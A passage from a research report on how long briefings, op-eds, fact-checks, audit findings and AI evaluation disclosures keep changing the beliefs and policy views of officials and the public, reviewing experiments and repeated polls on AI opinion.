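The weakest point of a published report is probably its reach. Varga's briefing has a captive audience, but officials have to choose to read a system card on a company's website. If a disclosure raises the chance of some action by 10 percentage points among officials who read it, and one in ten does, the average effect across all officials is one percentage point. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need 100 times as many officials to detect this effect as it would if everyone had read the report. An institute can reach more officials by delivering results in person, or by giving the results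 to staff who share an office with them.

A mayor who waited a year to adopt reminder letters was still acting on sound information. Some responses to an AI briefing would also still make sense a year later, such as a standing order to install security updates quickly. But if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 13-fold in 15 months, the shortest delay before the Brazilian interviews. By then, a rule that applied only to models above the level reported at the briefing would cover far more models than its drafters had in mind.

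## How long information lasts among the public, given once or repeatedly

None of the field experiments measured officials' beliefs both right after a briefing and again later, so none can show how fast a belief fades. Researchers who took both measurements with members of the public found that some messages lose most of their effect within a day, while others keep about half of it for a month.

### Opinion pieces that still worked after a month

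Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. About a sixth read nothing. The rest each read one of five real newspaper opinion pieces that argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax or replacing veterans' government-run health care with vouchers. Everyone answered the same policy questions that day, 10 days later and 30 days later.

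Reading a piece for two to four minutes moved attitudes on its subject by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations and barely changed attitudes on the other subjects. In other words, if half of the people who read nothing agreed with an author, about 70% of that author's readers did. Roughly half of the original effect remained after 10 days, and roughly half still remained after 30 days.

Coppock and colleagues had expected the decline to continue. If the effect had kept halving every 10 days, only an eighth would have been left by day 30. They suggest that the immediate reaction comes partly from the article bringing certain considerations to mind, which wears off quickly, and partly from the reader learning something, which lasts. Nakajima similarly explained the education officials' same-day reaction to a bare estimate as mostly spurious.

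The study's setting probably inflated the articles' effects. Participants were paid to read them, whereas a newspaper reader can skip a headline she dislikes and may find the opposite case on the same page. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars had written four of the five articles, though it had agreed that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

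The same team ran a version for people closer to policy. They emailed 32,498 journalists, academics, lobbyists, financiers, congressional staff and state policymakers, and 2,181 (under 7%) took part. They offered no payment, because many officials may not accept gifts. Participants read one of four pieces or nothing. The pieces moved their views by 0.28 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.58 for the same pieces in the Mechanical Turk sample.

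*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of corrections to the paper, makes it less likely that the professionals just skimmed. It reports that their average reading time was only 17 seconds below the other sample's, and that they spent 31 seconds longer than the other sample on the veterans piece. That piece moved them by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the other readers, perhaps because they already knew the arguments.

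The effect on the professionals also fell by about half in 10 days, and Coppock and colleagues didn't survey them again. Only 1,358 professionals answered the follow-up, or around 270 per group. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a remaining effect of 0.14 against the control group would take about 800 people per group. The estimate of one half is therefore much less reliable for the professionals, who most resemble policymakers.

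### What happened to a set of fact-checks

A fact-check is closer to a test result than an opinion piece is, because it corrects a single belief instead of arguing for a policy. During the 2020 US election, researchers ran eight panel experiments with 17,629 people to measure how long corrections lasted. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, 49% of the initial effect on beliefs remained after one week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34%, but the 95% interval ran from −7% to 76%, which is consistent both with no remaining effect and with the 50% that the opinion pieces kept for a month.

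The original article gave these figures as 66% and 50% and claimed that the effect was still detectable after two weeks. The errata withdraw the two-week claim, because its only statistical support came from code that analysed the wrong survey round. The two percentages came from an earlier draft's analysis.

The average also hides differences between corrections. The researchers followed six corrections into the third round, five of which had worked at first. One of those five, about a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children from their families, had hardly faded, while none of the others still had a detectable effect. With so few corrections, luck may explain which one lasted. But a persistence ratio of a third can mean that every message keeps a third of its effect or that one message in three keeps nearly all of it, and an institute planning a disclosure would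 respond differently in each case.

Researchers used to worry that corrections could have a "backfire effect", which is worse than fading because it makes people believe the falsehood more strongly. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and news coverage exaggerated this finding, which came partly from his own work. Corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate when people receive them, so if false beliefs survive, the reason must be what happens afterwards.

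### Climate coverage followed by doubt

Other people's messages may be one reason information doesn't last. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, surveyed Americans about climate change in four rounds, and 2,898 people answered the last one. The first round tested news coverage of climate science. In the second and third, according to The Independent's *Scientific coverage of climate crisis can change minds, but only fleetingly*, participants read another science article, an opinion article sceptical of climate science, an article about the partisan debate, or something unrelated. In the fourth, they only answered questions. In every round, the researchers asked participants whether climate change was happening and had a human cause, and whether they favoured government action and renewable energy.

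Science coverage immediately made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans and people who had denied that humans cause climate change. Nyhan and colleagues found that both gains faded, and they call the gains in accuracy "short lived". Sceptical opinion articles also "all but eliminated" the benefit of science coverage, according to George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*. Articles about the partisan fight had no such effect. Undoing what people have learned may take an argument against the evidence rather than just a reminder that politicians disagree.

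In an earlier experiment with 2,167 people, reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a statement that scientists agree on human-caused climate change raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants also read a false claim that no such consensus exists. The false claim on its own lowered estimates by only 9 points.

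People who saw both the consensus message and the false claim ended roughly where they started, though they would have ended about 11 points higher if the two effects had simply added up. The false claim therefore lowered their estimates by about 20 points, more than twice the drop among people who hadn't heard about the consensus. People who have just raised their estimate have more room to lower it, and they may not hold the new figure firmly. Participants kept part of the gain when they were warned beforehand that political groups try to mislead the public. The researchers measured all this in one sitting, so they couldn't tell whether the warning's effect lasted.

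Likewise, if officials briefed on AI will hear an objection within days, the briefer probably does better to raise it herself, although fairly stating a test's limits differs from warning about other people's motives.

### Audit findings sent by WhatsApp

Torres-Raposo and Duch (2025), in *Government Audits of Municipal Corruption and Belief Updating*, tested information much more like an evaluation report. In 2021, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 Chileans to one of two videos on their phones. One was a 50-second summary of the national auditor's findings on the viewer's own municipality. It gave the amount of money involved in irregularities, the number of flu vaccines that money could have bought, and whether things had improved since the last audit. The other gave neutral facts about the municipality, such as its population.

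A week later, people who had seen the audit findings saw their local government as more corrupt than the control group did, and a month later they still did. Supporters of the mayor's party changed their beliefs as much as everyone else, which is some evidence against motivated reasoning, at least when the source has a reputation for independence. Chileans rank the auditor among the government institutions they trust most.

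Torres-Raposo and Duch took no measurement on the day of the video, so their study can't be used to calculate a persistence ratio. One advantage of the delay is that any change that came only from having the subject fresh in mind had a week to wear off before their first measurement.

But beliefs hardly varied with the amount of wrongdoing in the video. Viewers seem to have learned that their town hall had a problem without learning how big it was, even though they could earn a bonus for accurate answers. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers couldn't choose at random which municipalities had serious irregularities. Still, it fits experiments that Torres-Raposo and Duch cite by Coibion and colleagues (2023), D'Acunto and Weber (2024) and Roth and Wohlfart (2020), in which people shifted their beliefs after reading economic data but often absorbed the numbers only partly.

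This could be a serious limitation for AI evaluations. Citizens who read that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts might end up with the same belief as citizens who read that it succeeded in 9 of 10. They would then see nothing new in a later report of a much more capable model. Conversely, a report that the danger had shrunk might still alarm people because it mentioned the danger.

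However, people's reactions to a problem can also depend on what they expected. Torres-Raposo and Duch describe a study by Arias and colleagues (2022) of Mexican audits, in which voters who had expected a lot of corruption thought better of the incumbent after reading the findings, because these were less bad than they had assumed. An AI evaluation could also reassure someone who had expected worse.

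The Chilean videos had no detectable effect on how people voted or on whether they donated money to the municipality, but audits have changed elections elsewhere. In Brazil, a mayor's chance of re-election was 53% if auditors found nothing and 20% if they found three irregularities (Ferraz and Finan 2008, cited by Torres-Raposo and Duch). In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and colleagues (2016) found that re-election rates fell from 40% to 22% where audits had uncovered corruption, and voters there learned about the findings mainly from conventional media. Unlike a private video, which reaches one voter once, press coverage reaches a whole town, and rivals can keep quoting it until polling day.

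### Why some effects last longer

The table puts these results side by side.

| Study | Message | Interval | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graeber and colleagues | A statistic | 1 day | 0.27 |
| Graeber and colleagues | A story | 1 day | 0.68 |
| *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* | A fact-check | 1 week | 0.49 |
| The same experiments | A fact-check | Over 2 weeks | 0.34, could be zero |
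| Coppock and colleagues, public | An opinion piece | 10 days | About 0.5 |
| Coppock and colleagues, public | An opinion piece | 30 days | About 0.5 |
| Coppock and colleagues, professionals | An opinion piece | 10 days | About 0.5 |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Climate science coverage | Later survey rounds | Below 1 (the effect faded) |
| Torres-Raposo and Duch | An audit video | 1 month | None (no same-day measurement), but an effect remained |

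Time alone doesn't explain the differences, since the lowest ratio comes from the shortest interval. A bare statistic lost a larger share of its effect in a day than an opinion piece did in a month.

How long information lasts depends partly on the kind of message. Graeber and colleagues define stories as qualitative accounts of individual cases and statistics as quantitative summaries. They found that statistics moved beliefs more at first, but kept only about 27% of their effect after a day, while stories kept 68%. A story that started with 40% of a statistic's effect would therefore have caught up by then (0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 0.27). A newspaper opinion piece gives readers arguments and examples, which offer them more ways to recall its point later.

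Stories can still affect people's beliefs when they turn out to be false. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran online experiments that paid people for accurate beliefs. False numbers had little or no effect on those beliefs, but false stories had a substantial effect. A company can correct a wrong score in a system card and expect readers to discard the old figure. If it gives legislators a striking demonstration and later finds an error in the test setup, the correction may not undo the impression. A demonstration is therefore a good way to make a belief last, but a bad way to present a result that testers aren't sure of.

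The effect also depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the 2020 election experiments, fact-checks changed beliefs roughly 13 times as much as they changed feelings towards the politicians and institutions involved. Porter's slides, *Science Misinformation*, describe experiments on COVID-19 vaccines in ten countries. Corrections in those experiments had no effect on vaccination or attitudes to vaccines, although the samples were large enough to have a good chance of detecting small effects. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, information about the scientific consensus shifted beliefs but did not increase support for policy action or donations.

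Nyhan and colleagues found an immediate rise in support for government action on climate change, and the opinion pieces changed policy attitudes a great deal. The opinion pieces may have had more effect on these attitudes because readers of an opinion piece are told which policy to support and why, while readers of a fact-check or a consensus figure have to work that out themselves. An AI evaluation is normally more like a fact-check, so an official might remember its result correctly months later without ever having connected it to a decision.

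Some of the spread may also come from inflated first measurements in studies that show participants a number, because participants can simply copy it when asked right afterward. Participants who read an opinion piece and then rate their views on a seven-point scale have no such answer to copy.

### Hearing it again

Nyhan and colleagues' climate panel comes closest of these experiments to testing repetition, because some participants read science articles in several rounds while others went on to something else. But it doesn't separate repetition from recency. Participants who read science articles in all of the first three rounds had also read one more recently than those who read them only in the first. If they gave more accurate answers in the fourth round, the most recent article alone might explain it. In their abstract, the researchers draw conclusions about fading and about sceptical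 articles, but not about whether repetition makes a belief last.

The same difficulty affects research on "inoculation", in which people read a warning about misleading arguments before encountering them. In one experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, some participants read the warning once, while others read it again after about 10 days. On day 30, the researchers tested how well participants resisted a misleading petition. The paper concludes that such boosters increase long-term resistance.

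Comparing people who read a warning once with people who read it twice can make the second reading seem to slow forgetting even if it doesn't. Suppose the warning's effect halves every 10 days, and a second reading on day 10 adds as much as the first. People who read it once have 12.5% of the initial effect left on day 30. People who read it twice have 150% right after the second reading and 37.5% on day 30, although they forget at the same rate. To show that the second reading slowed forgetting, researchers would have to compare people who had all read the warning equally recently, some for the first time and some for the second.

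If an institute plans to keep reporting, it may be enough for each report to renew the effect of the last one. Whether the effect lasts without renewal becomes important if the reports stop or an official misses a few.

Whether repeated reporting builds up a belief or merely refreshes it depends on whether the fading stops. In the earlier example of quarterly reports, the effect halved every month and very little built up. Suppose instead that each report adds 10 percentage points, and that this effect fades by half and then holds steady, as the effect of the opinion pieces seemed to do between day 10 and day 30. The first report leaves 5 points after three months, the second brings the total to 10 after six, and four reports leave 20 after a year, compared with 5 from a single report. Both versions are simplifications. The second assumes that a pattern seen over 30 days continues for a year,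 and none of the ratios in the table comes from a follow-up later than day 30.

Repetition also seems to make a claim more believable without adding evidence, even to people with reasons to reject it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people who accepted climate science. Participants believed claims that matched their views more than claims that didn't, but seeing a claim again made it seem truer, by about as much for sceptical claims as for scientific ones.

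A government institute that repeats its findings would gain some credibility from familiarity alone, but so would a lobbyist who repeats that the tests are meaningless. If the institute reports once and its critics speak every week, the critics benefit more from familiarity.

Evidence about repetition over years comes from outside the laboratory. People in Merseyside, in north-west England, have boycotted the Sun, long the country's most widely read newspaper, for more than 30 years. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* uses yearly surveys to compare how attitudes to the European Union changed there and in other northern English counties, and concludes that sustained media campaigns influence public opinion in the long term. The comparison assumes that, without the boycott, attitudes in Merseyside would have changed in parallel with those elsewhere, which nobody can check directly.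 Reading a newspaper most days for decades also involves far more exposure than reading four reports a year, and the newspaper tries to persuade its readers, which a testing institute shouldn't do.

### Citizens at home and officials at work

As with the public, part of policymakers' first reaction probably disappears within days, and a message that gives reasons probably lasts longer than a number, as it did for Nakajima's education officials. In the opinion piece study, professionals at first moved about half as far as the public but seemed to lose a similar share of that change in 10 days. This limited evidence doesn't suggest that policymakers forget faster or slower than the public.

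Officials and the public differ more in how often they use the information afterwards. Someone paid a dollar to read about Amtrak may never think about railway funding again. An official who works on cyber security gets regular reminders of her briefing and may need the result to do her job. If lack of use causes much of the fading among the public, the information should fade more slowly for her. A legislator who sits on six committees and heard one briefing on AI is probably more like the person who read about Amtrak.

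Officials also face opposition that survey participants mostly don't. In the climate experiments, participants saw counter-messages only because researchers showed them. A minister who receives a worrying test result can expect to hear from companies that sell the model, campaigners who think the result understates the risk, and colleagues who want the money for something else. Some of them will be paid to lobby her repeatedly. Judging by the climate results, a well-made objection could weaken a disclosure's effect more than several weeks of forgetting would. However, an official often knows who is lobbying her and why, and unlike a survey participant, she can ask an adviser to check the objection.

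## Experiments that inform legislators and citizens about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and tested which kind of message got a response. AI was much newer to these legislators than climate change and taxes were to the public, which had heard about both for years before researchers tested messages on them.

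### Stories and fact sheets by email

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China, or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one stressing economic and technological competition and the other ethics and social effects. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

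Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical version did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

These are relative increases, so they don't show how many offices responded. If 3% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would mean one extra office in a hundred, and the gap between stories and expert information would be about one office in 550.

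In a later article for a general audience, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but a click is weak evidence of persuasion. Someone in the office, perhaps an aide, clicks because the email looks interesting, before reading the linked page. Attending a webinar takes more commitment, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's beliefs about AI before or after. The control email also gave people less reason to click, since an organization's website is less tempting than the story of a wrongful arrest.

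Even if stories and expert information attract equal interest, their effects may not last equally long. Graeber and colleagues found that stories kept far more of their effect after a day than statistics did. Schiff and Schiff's experiment can't show whether the same was true of the stories and expert information it tested.

The results are more useful for predicting who will look at a voluntary disclosure. Engagement was higher in professional legislatures, which have more staff and resources. Some state legislatures, by contrast, meet for only a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislators with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach.

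Engagement was also higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. If novelty was the reason, a similar email would attract less interest today. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also found local officials more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects in 2023 than in 2022. For both reasons, the 2021 results are a poor guide to how many legislators would open an AI evaluation now. The finding about stories may still hold, because Penn State researchers have since reached a similar conclusion about researchers' emails to lawmakers on other subjects (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*).

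### A forecast that people may not have believed

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a survey of 2,440 US adults that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that AI and robots could replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, but the predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

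Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, the forecasts modestly raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones, and the 2026 forecast did not cause the most, although one psychological theory holds that people take a risk more seriously when it seems close. Taken individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

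Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. In March 2024, the start of 2026 was less than two years away, and a nurse could look around her ward and conclude that no machine would replace her by then. She would give the 2026 forecast a weight close to zero in the updating formula.

Disbelief can explain why the early dates had so little effect, but it doesn't fully explain why the late date had more. If the nurse had expected a machine to take her job in 2050, believing the 2060 forecast should have made her feel safer. The forecast should have worried her only if she had expected the change after 2060, or never. Or she may have paid little attention to the year and worried because she had just read that experts expected machines to replace nurses. Viewers of the Chilean audit videos likewise seem to have noticed the problem but not its size.

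The difference between the dates could also be due to chance. With about 610 people per group, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or larger. If all three forecasts had a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, each would have had about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance, so one significant result out of three would not be surprising. For the same reason, the study is better evidence against a large effect on policy preferences than against a small one.

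Researchers could test the disbelief explanation by asking people how credible they found each date, or by attributing the same date to more and less trusted sources. Menon and Zhang did neither, and they acknowledge that their survey can't track how an individual's views change over time. They call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", but a single survey can only show that people resisted one message at one point in time.

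A forecast is also easier to dismiss than a test result. The nurse can wait and see whether the experts were right about 2026, whereas an evaluation reports something a model has already done. An evaluation may therefore change beliefs about AI more than the experiment suggests. There is less reason to expect that this would affect policy preferences, because the extra concern the experiment produced had no detectable effect on them.

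### What people infer from one answer

Someone who accepts a test result still has to infer how the AI will do on untested tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge AI by what humans find hard, and measured how much this misleads them. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to ChatGPT and to human adults. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the humans. ChatGPT was about as likely to solve the problems humans found hard as the ones they found easy.

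Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's chances of solving some of the problems, with small bonuses for accuracy. On average, participants expected it to solve about 90% of the problems that humans found easiest and 65% of those they found hardest, but it actually solved around 80% of both.

Participants then revised a prediction after seeing whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem. A success raised their predictions more if the problem was hard for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that solving a problem that 87% of people got wrong raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than solving one that only 7% got wrong. Failing an easy problem lowered predictions by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

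A teacher might infer that a pupil who solves a difficult equation can probably add fractions, and that one who can't add fractions will probably struggle with the equation. This reasoning didn't work for ChatGPT, whose results were unrelated to how difficult people found the questions.

Part of the 13 points may instead be due to similarity, since participants were predicting performance on a hard problem, and a success on another hard problem was more relevant to it than a success on an easy one. But similarity can't explain the reaction to failures, because failing an easy problem lowered predictions more, even though it resembled the problem in question less.

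By the same reasoning, an official who has seen a model make a childish mistake may assume it can't be dangerous. Dreyfuss and Raux also predict from theory that, as the technology keeps improving, people who judge it by human standards will start using it too late and then use it for too much, including tasks that humans still do better.

Seeing more results doesn't necessarily correct the error. In another of their experiments, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best strategy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

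Roughly half of the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. The others dealt with the same system presented as an anonymous "black box". At the end, everyone chose who should handle a final set of problems.

| How the researchers presented the AI | Chose the best strategy | Chose the AI for everything |
|---|---|---|
| With a name and human-like behaviour | 55% | 34% |
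| As a black box | 73% | 15% |

Some participants were unlucky. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly between humans and the AI would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as the humans about three times in ten. Luck affected both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

An institute that reports regularly could reduce both problems. It can run far more tests than any reader will see and publish separate success rates for different kinds of task. It can also describe the model as a system under test rather than as a colleague. But if each report features only the most impressive new result, readers may become more confident in a mistaken general impression.

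The maths experiments used an old model, and later models are much better at maths. But the experiments measured how people reason, and that reasoning will still mislead them wherever a model's strengths differ from a person's. Expertise in another field may not protect them. Dreyfuss and Raux cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who found that highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged which tasks it could do.

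### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) registered an experiment that also recorded what people did after it ended. Dreyfuss and Raux have since reported the experiment. The 905 participants were parents or expecting a child. They saw real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had answered the wrong question.

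Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, while others saw stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is still about car seats, unlike advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer in the experiment as equally useless.

The strange mistakes lowered people's beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more than the ordinary ones did. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%.

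That last difference suggests an effect on behaviour outside the survey, but it is between about 6 people and 15 people and is only just statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Raux also did not ask participants again later what they thought of Dewey, so those who stayed away may have kept their low opinion of it or just forgotten about it.

Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but participants couldn't have known that from a few of its failures. A bizarre answer during a demonstration to legislators could do similar damage to a model's reputation.

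### Conversations, talks and unfinished trials

People might learn more about AI by using it than by watching it. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues) tested this with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the participants had a short conversation with one. As the title indicates, the conversation affected their feelings about that experience but not about AI as a whole. If half of the participants used the chatbot, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest change in attitudes to AI.

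This result resembles that of the college savings study, in which state officials accepted one trial's finding without clearly changing their general view. It may not conflict with the maths experiments, where people generalized too readily, because those participants were generalizing from one maths problem to another. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which people drew conclusions about a model's ability in physics from its ability in maths, but not about its grasp of literature. Similarly, a hacking test might make an official expect too much of a model at other computing tasks without changing what she thinks it knows about biology.

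More recent work covers arguments about AI's dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The survey covered existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The researchers compared people's estimates of the risk, their confidence and the priority they gave to reducing it before and after the talk. They also looked at whether prior familiarity with the subject made a difference.

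People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more interested in the subject than most legislators. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether the audience learned something or only wanted to agree with the speaker.

Randomized trials would deal with that problem better, but some haven't published results. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered trial of how beliefs about AI progress affect people's decisions about learning, and is due to end on 30 September 2026. The researchers are keeping the design secret so that participants don't learn it, and the registry listed no results in March.

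In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economic theory. Participants would then answer questions about jobs, incomes and AI regulation, and could sign up to improve their skills. The registry listed no paper in October.

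Their design tests salience by beginning the questions with "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" for a random half of participants. If this phrase changes answers among people who watched the unrelated video, then merely bringing AI to mind is enough to change them, and some of the effect of the other videos may come from attention too. The registered plan describes no later survey, so the planned experiment can't show whether either effect lasts.

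### Sending legislators a real evaluation

Schiff and Schiff reached real policymakers but sent them no test results. Dreyfuss and Raux showed real AI answers, but only a few per person, and their participants were members of the public. Neither study measured beliefs again weeks later or used a report from a named evaluator, such as AISI, that gives the number of attempts and explains what the test left out.

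Researchers could combine the two approaches by emailing an AISI report to a random half of the 7,300 state legislative offices and then surveying both halves. If 7% answered, roughly the share of professionals who took part in the opinion piece study, each group would have about 255 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. If 60% of them answered again three months later, the study could detect only effects of 0.32 or more. An initial effect of 0.3 that had faded by half would be far too small to detect. Even a 7% response rate might be hard to get, since Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* had survey answers about AI from only 129 state legislators.

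Clicks are easier to collect than survey answers. The researchers could email AISI's next report to every office three months later and count how many opened it. If offices that had received the first report opened the second more often than the other offices did, the first would have had a lasting effect on their interest. The researchers would still have to ask the offices what they believed, and might get more answers by asking the aide who handles technology two or three questions.

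## Surveys repeated as AI advanced

Researchers and pollsters have also asked officials and the public the same questions about AI before and after major events. Because these surveys lack a control group, they can show when opinion changed and whether it changed back, but seldom why.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang, reports surveys of 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months before the second survey. The questions were identical, but each survey used a new random sample, so the results show how officials' views changed as a group, not whether any individual official's views did.

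| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expected it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 24, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new sample's party mix doesn't explain it either. Republicans, who support regulation less, made up 59% of the second sample and 55% of the first, so with a constant mix the rise would have been about half a point larger. Support grew more among Republicans than among Democrats, but Democrats' support had less room to grow, and the difference in growth wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' model.

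Other views seemed stable. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance or democracy between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. However, each official answered only five of the 15 questions on specific policies, so each question had about 170 answers a year. By the usual sample-size formula, that is enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Everyone answered the question about regulation in general, so a change there was easier to detect.

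Oddly, officials became much gloomier about the period up to 2100 without clearly changing their expectations for any particular harm before 2050. They may have grown uneasy about AI in general. The long-term question is also a less reliable comparison, because the researchers used it in their experiment with prompts too.

An official could also have come to favour regulation without learning anything new about AI. In 2022, an official who had never thought about the subject couldn't answer "don't know" to the question about regulation, and may have chosen the neutral option. A year later, with AI constantly in the news, she may have picked "agree" because AI now seemed like the sort of thing governments regulate. AI would have become more salient to her and her policy preference would have changed, but her beliefs about what AI could do would have stayed the same. The survey didn't ask about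 current capabilities.

Support for regulation rose sharply even though, across both years, just over half of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, including the release of GPT-4 and rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google. Officials could also try ChatGPT themselves, which they can't do with a test result. Without a third survey, nobody knows whether support for regulation stayed at 74%.

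### A jump in 2023, then three flat years

Surveys of the public cover a longer period. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports whether US adults were more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 52% by August 2023, and 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years.

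The change therefore lasted, for at least two possible reasons. People may have formed a view in 2023 and kept it, which is what a one-off disclosure is meant to achieve. Or three years of news about AI may have sustained a concern that would otherwise have faded. Polls would show the same result in both cases, but if the news stopped, concern would fall only in the second.

Concern also didn't grow as fast as AI's capabilities. Models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks rose more than fivefold in the two years from late 2023, while Pew's figure barely changed. People may still have learned from these advances, since someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become far more worried and still give the same answer.

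In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), by contrast, concern fell and then returned. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup asked about harm and good, whereas Pew asked about feelings, and people can get used to a technology they still dislike.

Gallup also asked whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse, or about as well, which is closer to a question about beliefs in AI's capability. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. For hiring recommendations it barely changed. Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task. Three years of new models and publicity seem to have moved these beliefs only slightly, though the questions didn't cover hacking, where AISI has measured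 some of the fastest progress.

The answer choices matter a lot when comparing polls. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that many people choose a middle answer when offered one. Pew and Gallup both offer one, and both find that only 9% of Americans are positive about AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, where almost everyone picked a side, 42% called AI good for society and 57% called it bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

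Comparing polls from different organizations can create a false trend. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov (2026). In September, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The gap could come entirely from how the pollsters recruited people or worded the question, so these two figures don't establish that alarm about AI faded over the summer.

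### Before April 2026 and after July

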